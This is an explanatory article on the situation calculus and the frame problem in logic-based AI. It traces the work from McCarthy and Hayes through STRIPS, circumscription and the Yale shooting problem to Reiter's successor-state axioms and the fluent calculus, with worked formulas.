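# The situation calculus and the frame problem in logic-based AI

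## Describing actions in logic, and the frame problem

The situation calculus is a way of describing actions and their effects in formal logic. The computer scientist John McCarthy introduced it in 1963 and developed it with Patrick Hayes in 1969. It belongs to logic-based artificial intelligence, in which researchers write what a program knows as logical formulas and the program decides what to do by deduction. Describing actions this way leads to the frame problem. Formulas that state what an action changes do not determine what stays the same, and stating each unchanged fact separately takes far more formulas than stating the changes.

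### A program that acts on what it can prove

McCarthy presented a proposed program called the Advice Taker at a conference in Teddington, England, in December 1958. *Programs with Common Sense*, his paper in the 1959 conference proceedings, describes how the program would draw conclusions from a list of premises and carry out any conclusion that was a command. He chose the name because he hoped people could improve the program's behaviour by giving it new facts, without rewriting it.

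In McCarthy's worked example, a person at a desk at home has to get to the airport, and the intended conclusion is an instruction to walk to the car. In the *Discussion of the Paper*, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel asked how a machine with millions of facts in memory would pick out the few to use as premises. He also doubted that the conclusion followed, since the traveller might call a taxi or cancel the flight. McCarthy replied that the conceptual difficulties already arose in an example this simple, and that once someone had solved them it would be easy to make the model more complex.

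The Advice Taker needed a language for facts about actions, and McCarthy (1963) began to develop one in *Situations, Actions, and Causal Laws*. He wanted the facts of a situation, together with some general axioms, to logically imply that a person can achieve a certain goal by taking certain actions. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, replaced that language with a better one and set out the project more fully. They divided intelligence into two parts. The epistemological part is a representation of the world from which the solution to a problem follows, and the heuristic part is the mechanism that finds the solution. Their paper dealt only with the epistemological part. To isolate it, they imagined a "Missouri program" (motto: "Show me") that never searches for a proof. A person gives it proof steps, which it checks,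 and it acts once the checked steps establish that it should.

McCarthy (1977) later turned the division into a test in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*. A theory is epistemologically inadequate if no program, however fast, could reach the goal by deduction from it. It is only heuristically inadequate if some program could, but none at a reasonable speed.

### Situations, fluents and results

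In the 1969 paper, a situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe a situation in full, so one names it s and states some facts about it. A fluent is a function of situations, and its value is typically true or false. For example, raining(x, s) is true if it is raining at place x in situation s. McCarthy borrowed the word from Newton, who used it for a quantity that depends on time. Time is also a fluent, because a program comparing two courses of action has to consider several situations that occur at the same time.

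The 1963 memo expressed change with an operator, cause, which meant that a situation would lead at some later point to one where a given fluent held. In 1969 McCarthy and Hayes gave the later situation a name of its own. The term result(p, σ, s) stands for the situation that results when person p carries out action σ, starting in s. One of their first formulas concerns a safe, written here as x, and a key, k:

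at(p, x, s) ∧ has(p, k, s) ∧ fits(k, x) → open(x, result(p, opens(x, k), s))

The sign ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". If p is at the safe in situation s and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results when p opens it with the key. The conditions to the left of the arrow are the action's preconditions. The predicate "fits" has no situation argument because the formula treats a key's fit as constant.

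Since result(p, σ, s) is a situation, another action can start from it, and nested terms of this form describe a sequence of actions. McCarthy and Hayes also allowed strategies with tests and loops, which they wrote like ALGOL programs. In one, a man walks 17 blocks south, turns right and keeps walking until the street sign reads "Chestnut Street".

Later authors usually write do(a, s) for the situation that results from performing action a in situation s, and leave out the person when there is only one agent. In Ray Reiter's later version of the calculus, a situation is the history of actions performed since the start.

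### The robot and the vase

Suppose a robot has four actions: pickup(x), drop(x), repair(x) and paint(x, c), where x is an object and c a colour. Three fluents describe its world: holding(x, s), broken(x, s) and colour(x, c, s), where colour(x, c, s) means that x has colour c in situation s. Whether an object is heavy or fragile never changes.

Separate formulas can state the preconditions of actions, using a predicate Poss(a, s) that means "action a is possible in situation s". The sign ¬ means "not", and ↔ means "exactly when".

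- Poss(pickup(x), s) ↔ ¬holding(x, s) ∧ ¬heavy(x)
- Poss(drop(x), s) ↔ holding(x, s)
- Poss(repair(x), s) ↔ holding(x, s) ∧ broken(x, s)

Painting is always possible. The University of Edinburgh's lecture notes *The Situation Calculus and the Frame Problem* similarly use a predicate "applicable" to specify that the robot can move a block only if nothing is on top of it and its destination is clear.

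The effect axioms give what each action changes when it is possible:

- holding(x, do(pickup(x), s))
- ¬holding(x, do(drop(x), s))
- fragile(x) → broken(x, do(drop(x), s))
- ¬broken(x, do(repair(x), s))
- colour(x, c, do(paint(x, c), s))
- c ≠ d → ¬colour(x, d, do(paint(x, c), s))

Suppose a red, fragile vase stands on a table in the initial situation, S0. The axioms imply that if the robot picks the vase up and then drops it, the vase is broken.

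The six effect axioms do not imply that the vase is still red after the robot picks it up. A conclusion follows from a set of axioms only if it is true in every world where the axioms are true. Imagine a world in which every vase turns green the moment the robot lifts it. All six axioms are true in that world, because the only one about picking up concerns what the robot holds. The axioms do not imply that the vase is green either, so they leave its colour open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example in which someone paints an object blue and then moves it to the garden. It follows that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, even though it was just painted.

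### The telephone that might have gone

McCarthy and Hayes ran into this gap while formalising a telephone call. Person p wants to talk to person q. The strategy has two steps: look up q in the telephone book, then dial what p now takes q's number to be. They wrote down seven premises. At the start p has a telephone book and a telephone, q is listed in the book, and q is at home. After looking q up, p's idea of the number is the right one. If p has a telephone and q is at home, then dialling q's number puts the two in conversation. (The seventh premise only records that the telephone is a telephone.)

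These premises do not entail that the strategy works. The rule about dialling applies to the situation after the look-up, and the premises do not imply that p still has the telephone or that q is still at home in that situation. McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by adding to the premise about looking up a number that these two facts remain true afterwards if they were true before. They called the additions "quite ad hoc".

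McCarthy had made the same kind of addition in 1963, before the problem had a name, in a memo proving that a monkey can get some bananas by pushing a box under them and climbing on it. Under his premise about climbing, the monkey ends up on the box and the box stays where it was. Without stating that the box stays in place, he could not have shown that the monkey ends up under the bananas.

### Counting the frame axioms

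A formula that carries a fact forward through an action that does not affect it is a frame axiom. For picking things up and colour it is:

colour(x, c, do(pickup(y), s)) ↔ colour(x, c, s)

With n actions and m fluents, McCarthy and Hayes observed, one might have to write mn such conditions. The robot has four actions and three fluents, which makes 12 pairs:

| Action | holding | broken | colour |
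|---|---|---|---|
| pickup | changes | same | same |
| drop | changes | changes if fragile | same |
| repair | same | changes | same |
| paint | same | same | changes |

Seven of the 12 pairs involve no change, and each needs a frame axiom. The other five need attention as well, because an action changes only the object the robot applies it to. Dropping the vase should not break a cup on the shelf:

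x ≠ y → (broken(x, do(drop(y), s)) ↔ broken(x, s))

That adds five axioms, one for each pair that involves a change. One more is needed because dropping something that is not fragile leaves it as it was. In total, 13 formulas describe what stays the same and six describe what changes. A robot with 100 actions and 100 fluents has 10,000 action-fluent pairs, and nearly all of them need a frame axiom because most actions affect very little. Anyone who adds another action has to go through all 100 fluents again.

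The frame problem is how to state in logic what actions leave unchanged without writing nearly all of these axioms. McCarthy and Hayes sketched some remedies in the same paper, and successor-state axioms later reduced the count to one formula per fluent. McCarthy was right, in his reply to Bar-Hillel, that the difficulty would show up in a very small example. He also expected complexity to be easy to add after that, but this depended on finding a solution that did not swell with every new action and fluent.

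### Reading a plan off a proof

The Missouri program needs a person to supply its proofs. In *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (1969), Cordell Green of the Stanford Research Institute had a computer find them. His program, QA3, proved theorems by resolution, which assumes the opposite of the desired conclusion and derives a contradiction. To get a plan, Green asked the program to prove that a situation exists in which the goal is true. The proof has to construct that situation, and the term that names it lists the actions leading there.

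His first example has three axioms. An object is at position b in situation s1. If it is at b, pushing it from b to c puts it at c. If it is at c, pushing it from c to d puts it at d. The question is whether there is a situation in which the object is at d.

1. QA3 assumes that there is none. Alongside this assumption it keeps a placeholder, the "answer literal", for the situation it is looking for.
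2. If the object is never at d, then by the third axiom it is never at c, since a push would take it from there to d. The placeholder now contains a push from c to d.
3. By the second axiom the object is never at b either. The placeholder now contains a push from b to c, followed by the push from c to d.
4. But the object is at b in s1. This is the contradiction, and the placeholder reads push(object1, c, d, push(object1, b, c, s1)).

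Evaluated from the inside out, that term is the plan.

The method shows what goes wrong when a frame axiom is missing. If the goal is a situation in which the robot holds the vase and the vase is blue, the robot can paint the vase and then pick it up, or pick it up and then paint it. Neither plan has a proof from the effect axioms alone, because those axioms don't rule out that picking up the vase changes its colour, or that painting it makes the robot let go.

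Adding the frame axioms makes the proofs possible but long. Green pointed out that if a solution depends on many conditions in each state, the prover has to prove each condition again in every state, which takes a long time. If a plan has ten steps and its last step relies on 20 facts that were true at the start, the program may need about 200 small deductions to show that they still hold. Raphael (1970), in *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables*, listed this as a major disadvantage of Green's approach, and added that the approach's efficiency was very sensitive to the choice of predicates.

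Green's own trials with the Tower of Hanoi support Raphael's point. The player of this puzzle moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. Several people wrote axioms for it, and QA3 found no solution with many of their versions. With one version of 13 axioms, QA3 easily solved the three-disc puzzle, generating 98 clauses and keeping 25, of which 12 played no part in the proof. In that version a single predicate gives the contents of all three pegs, so each axiom about a move copies the untouched peg into the new state. This is a neat way round the frame problem for three pegs, but in a furnished house each axiom would have to copy the description of everything in the house that the action left unchanged. Green warned that even the puzzle could be much harder with four discs than with three.

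Another obstacle is that proof in first-order logic is only semi-decidable, as the Edinburgh notes point out. A suitable procedure will eventually find a proof if one exists, but may run forever if none does, so a planner cannot count on learning that a goal is unreachable. McCarthy and Hayes had set aside the heuristic part of the problem while granting that the two parts interact. Green's results suggest that they interact a great deal, since the program could find an answer from one correct description of a puzzle but not from another.

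### The qualification and ramification problems

The robot's axioms are too simple in two other ways, and each has become a problem with its own name.

The qualification problem is that nobody can list all the conditions an action needs to succeed. McCarthy and Hayes gave seven ways their telephone call could fail. For example, the page with q's number may be torn out, p may be blind, the company may have printed the wrong number, or q may suddenly be incapacitated. One could add a precondition to exclude each failure, but one can always think of another. McCarthy named the problem in 1977 and suggested that the frame problem might be a special case of it. On that view, "the vase keeps its colour unless something changes it" and "the call goes through unless something prevents it" are rules of the same kind.

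The ramification problem is how to account for an action's indirect effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard while a spoon is resting in the cup. The spoon moves too, although an axiom about moving cups would not normally mention spoons. Frame axioms are numerous, and indirect effects can also make them false. Green wrote one for his institute's robot, a wheeled cart that pushed boxes, stating that every object except the one being pushed stayed where it was. He noted that the pushed object might strike another and move it, which would make the axiom false. Any shortcut that treats whatever the axioms do not mention as unchanged can fail in the same way. It gives the right result for the vase, which stays red, but the wrong one for the spoon, which it leaves in the cupboard.

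## Assuming that everything else stays the same

When people describe an action, they mention what it changes and leave the listener to assume that everything else stays the same. The first family of remedies for the frame problem gives a program this assumption as a default, which holds unless there is a reason to drop it. McCarthy and Hayes sketched two versions in the paper that named the problem. One builds the default into the procedure that updates the program's description of the world, and the other into the logic.

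### Two proposals from 1969

When a computer executes an assignment such as x := 5, the variable x changes and every other variable keeps its value. The programmer does not have to write that down. McCarthy and Hayes suggested attaching a number of fluents to a "frame" and describing each action by the assignments it makes. If person p sets out from x to y, the description is:

location(p) := tryfor(y, x)

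The value of tryfor(y, x) is y if p can get there, and x if something blocks the way. The general rules for assignments imply that p still owns a telephone after the walk. McCarthy and Hayes saw a weakness in this approach, which is that parts of a situation, like the cup and the spoon, can change independently in some circumstances but depend on each other in others. They thought a feature of ALGOL might help, but did not develop the idea.

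Their other proposal added the operators "normally", "consistent" and "probably" to the logic. A program may add consistent(Φ) if the sentence Φ does not contradict the sentences it already has. From normally(Φ) and consistent(Φ) it may infer probably(Φ). In the telephone example, dialling q's number normally puts p and q in conversation, so the program concludes that they will probably talk, unless it has a statement that the telephone system is broken. They thought a similar method might handle many cases of the frame problem.

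McCarthy and Hayes knew that no general procedure can determine whether a sentence is consistent with a set of others. They also expected a program to sometimes derive both probably(Φ) and probably(¬Φ), and wanted this to trigger a search for the contradiction. They warned that their ideas were "very tentative and may prove useless, especially in their present form".

### STRIPS

A planner built for the Stanford Research Institute's robot soon put something close to the "frame" into practice. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, blamed the frame problem for the failure of Green's theorem-proving planner on any but trivial tasks. Their program keeps a list of formulas that describe the world, and each action has a precondition, a list of formulas to delete and a list of formulas to add. The action push(k, m, n), in which the robot pushes object k from place m to place n, looks like this:

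- Precondition: at(robot, m) and at(k, m)
- Delete: at(robot, m) and at(k, m)
- Add: at(robot, n) and at(k, n)

In one of their problems the robot has to gather three boxes in one place. It starts at a, and the boxes are at b, c and d. Suppose it has gone to c and now pushes box 2 from there to b:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| at(robot, c) | at(robot, b) |
| at(box1, b) | at(box1, b) |
| at(box2, c) | at(box2, b) |
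| at(box3, d) | at(box3, d) |

The program deletes two formulas, adds two, and leaves the other two unchanged. It would do the same amount of updating if the list also held 500 facts about walls and doors, and nobody has to write a frame axiom for any of them. Two more steps complete the plan: the robot goes to d and pushes box 3 to b. STRIPS found all four steps easily. Green's program had failed on this problem, although it had solved a simpler two-step version.

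STRIPS also improved planning by using a theorem prover only to answer questions about one state of the world at a time, such as whether a precondition is true. To choose actions, it finds where the proof of the goal fails and picks an action whose add list would let the proof continue. Fikes and Nilsson took this strategy from the General Problem Solver, an earlier program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. In a test with a corridor and four rooms, STRIPS took 66 seconds to plan how to push three boxes together, without exploring anything that the solution did not use. Theorem proving still took about 50 of those seconds.

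The lists allow this speed but can express less than axioms can. An effect axiom can state that dropping an object breaks it if it is fragile. An add list cannot include this condition, so the robot needs separate actions for dropping fragile and sturdy things. Stored conclusions can also become false. If two boxes stand at neighbouring places, the program may deduce that they are next to each other and add this to its list. When the robot pushes one of them away, the conclusion may stay in the list because the person who wrote the delete list did not foresee it. Fikes and Nilsson dealt with this by attaching to each derived formula the basic formulas it depends on, so that the program can check whether they are all still there. This does not help when the robot moves a cup with a spoon in it if the spoon's position is itself a basic formula.

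Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale University, later named this approach the "sleeping dog" strategy, after the advice to let sleeping dogs lie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the program modifies the parts of its description that represent something that has changed and does not examine the rest. The robot at the cupboard updates the cup's location and the cupboard's contents, and does not check for spoons. Most symbolic AI programs use some version of this strategy, which takes little computation and does no harm as long as the robot's task does not involve the spoon.

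### A logic that can take conclusions back

In STRIPS the default is part of the updating procedure, so the program has no formula about persistence to reason with. Researchers who wanted such a formula tried to formalise the assumption that an action does not change a given property unless there is evidence that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this assumption the common sense law of inertia.

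Classical logic cannot express a rule with an open-ended set of exceptions because it is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Suppose one axiom states that moving an object never changes its colour, and someone later adds that moving an object into a pot of paint does change it. The old conclusion remains alongside the new one, and the axioms contradict each other. Adding "unless it lands in paint" to the first axiom would avoid the contradiction, but the program would then have to prove that an object had not landed in paint before concluding that its colour is unchanged, and the next exception would mean rewriting the axiom again.

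McCarthy's answer was a nonmonotonic logic, in which a new premise can withdraw an earlier conclusion. He introduced the method in 1980 in *Circumscription*, as a way of formalising the leap from "these are the things I can show to have the property" to "these are the only things that have it". McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, then applied it to a single predicate, ab, for "abnormal". The law of inertia becomes:

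holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, a, s) → holds(f, do(a, s))

If fluent f is true in situation s, and is not abnormal with respect to action a in s, then it is still true after a. Writing the fluent as an argument of "holds" allows one formula to cover every fluent and every action. The formula is useless alone, since the program would have to prove ¬ab in each case. Circumscribing ab supplies those missing premises by assuming that ab is true of as few cases as the axioms allow. If A(ab, holds) stands for all the axioms together, and x for a combination of fluent, action and situation, the circumscribed theory is:

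A(ab, holds) ∧ ∀p ∀h [A(p, h) ∧ ∀x (p(x) → ab(x)) → ∀x (ab(x) → p(x))]

The sign ∀ means "for every". The part in brackets rules out any predicate p that could replace ab in the axioms but is true of only some of the cases that ab is true of. The predicate h replaces "holds" because what is true in each situation may have to change when the abnormalities do. A model is a possible world where the axioms are true, and it is minimal if no other model has only some of its abnormalities. A conclusion follows if it is true in every minimal model.

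McCarthy applied the method to an example in which birds fly unless they are abnormal in a certain respect, and ostriches are abnormal in that respect. If Tweety is a canary and Joe is an ostrich, the theory implies that Tweety can fly and Joe cannot. But the result can depend on which other predicates may vary while the abnormality predicate, ab, is minimized. If "bird", "ostrich", "penguin" and "canary" may all vary, and the axioms name no individual birds, there are no birds at all when ab is minimized. McCarthy proposed a separate statement of policy to specify what may vary, and admitted that this was somewhat unsatisfactory.

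### The Yale shooting problem

Steve Hanks and McDermott, both at Yale, checked whether circumscription gives the intended conclusions about actions. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, wrote four axioms about a gun and a person, whom later accounts call Fred:

1. holds(alive, S0)
2. holds(loaded, do(load, s))
3. holds(loaded, s) → ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ holds(dead, do(shoot, s))
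4. holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, a, s) → holds(f, do(a, s))

Under the first three axioms, Fred is alive at the start, loading the gun makes it loaded, and shooting him with a loaded gun kills him and is abnormal with respect to his staying alive. The fourth axiom is the law of inertia. Someone loads the gun, waits, and shoots Fred, which leads from S0 to S1, S2 and S3 in turn. No axiom mentions waiting, so the gun should stay loaded and Fred should die.

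The circumscribed axioms have two minimal models:

| | Intended model | Unintended model |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | alive | alive |
| S1, after loading | alive, loaded | alive, loaded |
| S2, after waiting | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded |
| S3, after shooting | dead, loaded | alive, not loaded |
| Only abnormality | "alive" when shooting | "loaded" when waiting |

In the unintended model the gun becomes unloaded while nothing is happening, and Fred survives. (It stays loaded after the shot in the intended model because no axiom mentions that firing empties it.)

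Both models are minimal because each has exactly one abnormality, and every model needs at least one. The gun is loaded in S1. If it is still loaded in S2, axiom 3 makes "alive" abnormal with respect to the shot. If it is not, axiom 4 makes "loaded" abnormal with respect to the wait. We can conclude whatever is true in both models, which is that Fred is alive in S2 and either alive or dead in S3.

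We reach the intended model by working forwards in time, assuming that waiting is normal and then concluding that the shot is abnormal. We reach the unintended one by working backwards from the assumption that the shot is normal. Fred then stays alive, so by axiom 3 the gun was not loaded, and it must have become unloaded during the wait. Circumscription compares sets of abnormalities without regard to when they happen.

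Hanks and McDermott found the same failure in Ray Reiter's default logic, whose default rules have the form "if you believe A, and B is consistent with your beliefs, then conclude C". A theory in this logic can have several "extensions", each a coherent set of conclusions. In the familiar examples, the rules plainly conflicted. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, there is one extension in which Nixon, who was both, is a pacifist and another in which he is not. The shooting theory has only one default rule, which is to assume that a case is not abnormal if that is consistent. It still has two extensions, because applying the rule to the shot prevents applying it to the wait. The nonmonotonic logic that McDermott had developed with Jon Doyle gave the same two results. So did a version with a different representation of time, which showed that the situation calculus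 was not the cause.

### Late changes and a stolen car

Yoav Shoham proposed choosing the model in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. The wait comes before the shot, so this preference rejects the model in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. Vladimir Lifschitz proposed pointwise circumscription, which minimises ab separately for each combination of fact, action and situation. Whoever writes the axioms adds a formula that sets the order of minimisation, and it can put earlier situations first. Ordinary circumscription is a special case of Lifschitz's method.

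Kautz (1986), in *The Logic of Persistence*, also formalized a preference for late changes. Model A is at least as good as model B if each change in A either also happens in B or comes after some change that happens only in B. He proved that the victim dies, then gave a case that his method gets wrong. He leaves his car in a parking lot in the morning and learns at time 1000 that it is gone. If changes happen as late as possible, the car was there until the last moment before he found out, but a thief could just as well have taken it five minutes after he parked.

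In the shooting case, the start and the actions are known and the reasoner has to predict the end, whereas in the car case the start and the end are known and it has to work out what happened in between. Preferring late changes suits prediction because causes come before their effects, but that does not justify the preference when the cause is unknown. Kautz concluded that a proper treatment of persistence needs a richer theory of causation. OSCAR, a later reasoning program, takes a step toward one. *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR* explains that the program's inferences from causal knowledge override its inferences that things stay as they were. For example, the knowledge that shooting someone with a loaded gun causes death defeats the presumption that Fred stays alive.

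Hanks and McDermott also objected to the repairs more generally. Circumscription was appealing because one simple addition to logic, the same for every problem, was supposed to give the right conclusions. With Shoham's or Lifschitz's method, someone has to work out which conclusions are right and then find a preference that produces them. "The real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion," they wrote, and restating it as a circumscription axiom adds little. They would have thought differently if the axioms had led to conclusions that nobody had foreseen, but the consequences of circumscription were very hard to work out for any sizeable theory.

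This objection is strong against a single, all-purpose default, since the preference that works for the gun fails for the car. It is weaker as an argument against using logic at all. Hanks had written a program that handled the shooting correctly by computing what persists in order of time, and he suspected that no default logic could describe what it did. Kautz showed that a logical formula could. Stating the preference as a formula also made it easier to see where it fails, and Kautz found the stolen-car case himself.

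### The frame default

Reiter had proposed a more direct default in 1980. If a property is true before an action, and it is consistent to assume that it is true afterwards, we conclude that it is. Lifschitz (2015), in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, points out that the Yale paper never tested this rule, because its version in default logic kept McCarthy's abnormality predicate. Nobody else had tried Reiter's rule on a specific domain by 1987, and the shooting problem cast doubt on it.

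In that year researchers noticed that rules in the programming language Prolog work like Reiter's defaults, because Prolog treats "not p" as true when it fails to prove p. This led to answer set programming, in which a program is a set of rules and a solver computes the sets of conclusions that the rules support. The end of the shooting story needs three rules:

- loaded(S2) ← loaded(S1), not ¬loaded(S2)
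- alive(S3) ← alive(S2), not ¬alive(S3)
- ¬alive(S3) ← loaded(S2)

The arrow means "if", and "not" means that the rules give no way to conclude what comes after it. The first two rules are the frame default, applied to the gun and to Fred. No rule gives the conclusion that the gun is unloaded in S2, so it stays loaded. The third rule then implies that Fred dies, which blocks the second rule. The rules give only one set of conclusions, the intended one.

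The solution works partly because the third rule applies in one direction only. Axiom 3 was an ordinary implication, so one could infer from Fred's survival that the gun was unloaded. If the effect of shooting were still written as an implication, the same backward inference would work under the frame default too. Lifschitz notes that the syntax of logic programs led people to write effects as one-way rules.

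These rules do no better with the stolen car. If the car is in the lot in the morning and gone at time 1000, the frame default leads to the conclusion that it was there until time 999. To improve on this, the programmer has to include theft as an action that may happen at any moment, and the solver then returns a separate set of conclusions for each possible time of the theft.

By 2001 the frame default was in use in the RCS Advisor, a program that checked whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre in space if several parts of its Reaction Control System failed. Flipping a switch in that system has many indirect effects. The programmers stated only the direct effect, that the switch changes position, and the rest followed from rules describing how the system was built. Lifschitz says they chose the frame default over a solution in classical logic because the classical solution is harder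 to extend to indirect effects. Similar rules could handle the spoon. One would place whatever is in the cup wherever the cup is, and another would state that an object is in only one place at a time. When the robot takes the cup to the table, these rules would put the spoon there too and block the default that would have left it in the cupboard.

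## Stating exactly when each fact changes: successor-state axioms

Reiter's frame default goes beyond classical logic. In *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, Reiter (1991) showed that classical logic can also express "nothing else changes", provided that the axiom writer can list everything that affects each fluent. He replaced the effect axioms and frame axioms with a single formula for each fluent, the successor-state axiom, which gives the exact conditions under which the fluent is true after any action.

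### Listing what can change a fact

In 1987 Andrew Haas proposed replacing the frame axioms for each fluent with a list of the actions that can change it. If a robot was holding an object and no longer is, it must have put the object down or dropped it. So if the robot does anything else, such as walking across the room, it is still holding the object afterwards. In *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, Schubert (1990) called such formulas explanation closure axioms because they give every possible explanation for a change.

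Schubert argued that these axioms take up little space because few actions change any given fluent. One can read the effect axioms as "this fluent changes if one of these actions occurs", and adding explanation closure roughly amounts to changing "if" to "if and only if", so the description grows by at most a constant factor. He called the argument intuitive and empirical because it relies on how people naturally write effect axioms.

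In 1989, Edwin Pednault gave a procedure for deriving frame axioms mechanically from effect axioms, assuming that the effect axioms cover every case in which an action makes a fluent true or false. People no longer have to work out the frame axioms themselves, but there are as many of them as before. Reiter combined Pednault's procedure with the compact axioms of Haas and Schubert.

### Deriving the robot's axioms

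For the fluent "broken", the derivation goes as follows.

1. Collect everything that makes the fluent true and everything that makes it false, with a variable a for the action:
   - a = drop(x) ∧ fragile(x) → broken(x, do(a, s))
   - a = repair(x) → ¬broken(x, do(a, s))

   The general names for the two left-hand sides are γ⁺ and γ⁻.
2. Assume that both lists are complete. This gives two explanation closure axioms:
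   - ¬broken(x, s) ∧ broken(x, do(a, s)) → a = drop(x) ∧ fragile(x)
   - broken(x, s) ∧ ¬broken(x, do(a, s)) → a = repair(x)
3. Add unique names axioms, which state that differently named actions are different and that drop(x) = drop(y) only if x = y. Without them, "paint" could be another name for "drop".
4. Combine the formulas from the first two steps into one of this form:

F(x, do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(x, a, s) ∨ (F(x, s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(x, a, s))

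The sign ∨ means "or". The fluent F is true after an action exactly when the action makes it true, or when it was true before and the action does not make it false. Soutchanski (2025) proves in *Lecture 1* that this formula is equivalent to the effect axioms and closure axioms together, as long as no action makes a fluent both true and false.

The robot's three successor-state axioms are:

- holding(x, do(a, s)) ↔ a = pickup(x) ∨ (holding(x, s) ∧ a ≠ drop(x))
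- broken(x, do(a, s)) ↔ (a = drop(x) ∧ fragile(x)) ∨ (broken(x, s) ∧ a ≠ repair(x))
- colour(x, c, do(a, s)) ↔ a = paint(x, c) ∨ (colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃d (a = paint(x, d) ∧ d ≠ c))

The sign ∃ means "there is". If the robot picks up the red vase, the third axiom implies that the vase is still red, because picking it up does not paint it. Adding causes only makes an axiom longer. For example, De Giacomo and Levesque, in *Progression and Regression Using Sensors*, also let a bomb break whatever is near it, which adds a case to γ⁺.

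These three axioms replace the robot's 19 earlier formulas. Soutchanski counts one successor-state axiom per fluent and one precondition axiom per action, for a total of F + A. The frame axioms could number as many as 2·F·A, because he counts staying true and staying false separately. With 100 fluents and 100 actions, that is 200 axioms instead of 20,000. The total leaves out the unique names axioms. 100 actions need about 5,000 of these, but they all follow one pattern and a program can generate them. Anyone who adds an action now needs to edit only the axioms for the fluents it changes.

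In the Yale shooting problem, no action unloads the gun, so the axiom for "loaded" is loaded(do(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ loaded(s), and the gun is still loaded after the wait. The axiom alive(do(a, s)) ↔ alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ loaded(s)) then implies that the shot kills Fred.

The method also avoids some unwarranted conclusions. Suppose the robot drops a vase and nobody knows whether it is fragile. Schubert pointed out that circumscription, by minimising change, implies that the vase does not break and therefore was not fragile. The successor-state axiom doesn't imply either conclusion or its opposite. In Kautz's stolen car example, an axiom stating that a parked car leaves only if someone drives or tows it away would imply that someone did so before time 1000, but not when.

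### Working backwards from a question

A basic action theory combines successor-state axioms with precondition axioms, unique names axioms, facts about the initial situation S0 and a few general axioms about situations. The general axioms arrange situations in a tree that starts at S0 and branches with every action, so two different sequences of actions never lead to the same situation, even if they leave the world in the same state.

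To answer a question about a later situation, a program can use regression, which removes one action at a time until the question concerns only S0. For example, it could use regression to determine whether the vase is broken after the robot drops it and then paints it blue.

broken(vase, do(paint(vase, blue), do(drop(vase), S0)))

The program replaces this with the right-hand side of the axiom for "broken", where a is now the painting. Painting is neither dropping nor repairing, so the first case is false and the second reduces to whether the vase was broken before the painting:

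broken(vase, do(drop(vase), S0))

The program applies the axiom again, with a as the drop. The action is drop(vase), so the first case reduces to fragile(vase). The drop is not a repair, so the second reduces to broken(vase, S0):

fragile(vase) ∨ broken(vase, S0)

The vase is broken at the end exactly when it was fragile or already broken, and the program can check this against the initial facts.

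Regression can also determine whether a sequence of actions is possible. In one of Soutchanski's examples, a student, Bill, registers for a course, drops it and drops it again. The second drop is possible only if Bill is still enrolled after the first. Regression reduces this condition to "false", so the sequence is impossible.

The second half of Reiter's title is "a completeness result for goal regression". In Soutchanski's version of this result, a basic action theory implies a statement about a given sequence of actions exactly when the initial facts and unique names axioms imply the regressed statement. Regression therefore gives every answer that the theory implies and no wrong ones. The proof does not use the general axioms about situations, one of which needs second-order logic.

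The theorem does not guarantee that a program can answer the regressed question. If the initial facts form a complete database, the program can look up the answer, but if they are arbitrary first-order formulas, a proof search may never end. The theorem also applies only when the question lists the actions, so to find a plan, a program still has to search for a sequence to test.

### Short axioms and long proofs

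Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes two frame problems. The representational problem is how much one has to write to specify what actions leave unchanged, and the inferential problem is how much computation it takes to work out what stays unchanged. Successor-state axioms solve only the representational problem.

In Thielscher's example, a nephew pours milk into his aunt's tea, and she drinks it and dies of poisoning. He had no chance to poison the tea beforehand, so the milk was poisoned. To apply the axiom about drinking, the program must first derive from the successor-state axiom for "alive" that the aunt was still alive after he poured the milk. Every other fact needed later also requires its own derivation at every step, just as it did with frame axioms. Regression can also make a question longer. If the axiom for each fluent mentions two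 others, the question can double in length with every action removed.

Schubert offered a partial answer. He showed that the "sleeping dog" strategy of STRIPS, which leaves facts alone unless something changes them, is sound deduction when it rests on explanation closure. Thielscher's own answer is the fluent calculus, in which a single term represents a whole state:

State(S0) = alive(nephew) ∘ alive(aunt) ∘ z

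The symbol ∘ joins facts in any order, and z stands for whatever else is true. Each action has state update axioms. This one concerns person p mixing x into y:

poisoned(x, s) ∧ ¬poisoned(y, s) → State(do(mix(p, x, y), s)) = State(s) ∘ poisoned(y)

The program adds one fact to the term, and everything else, including the unknown z, carries over in the same step. Thielscher gives a mechanical method for deriving such axioms from effect axioms and proves that the result is essentially equivalent to successor-state axioms. The method works for deterministic actions with finitely many effects. Carrying the other facts over in one step saves work, but it requires the program to match collections of facts regardless of their order, which is harder than matching ordinary terms.

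Another response is progression, in which the program replaces its description of the initial situation with a description of the new one after each action. This is much like how STRIPS updates its list, except that the description can be incomplete. Claßen and Liu (2026), in *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression*, consider progression better suited to practical use than regression, because a program must regress every new question but progresses its description only once per action.

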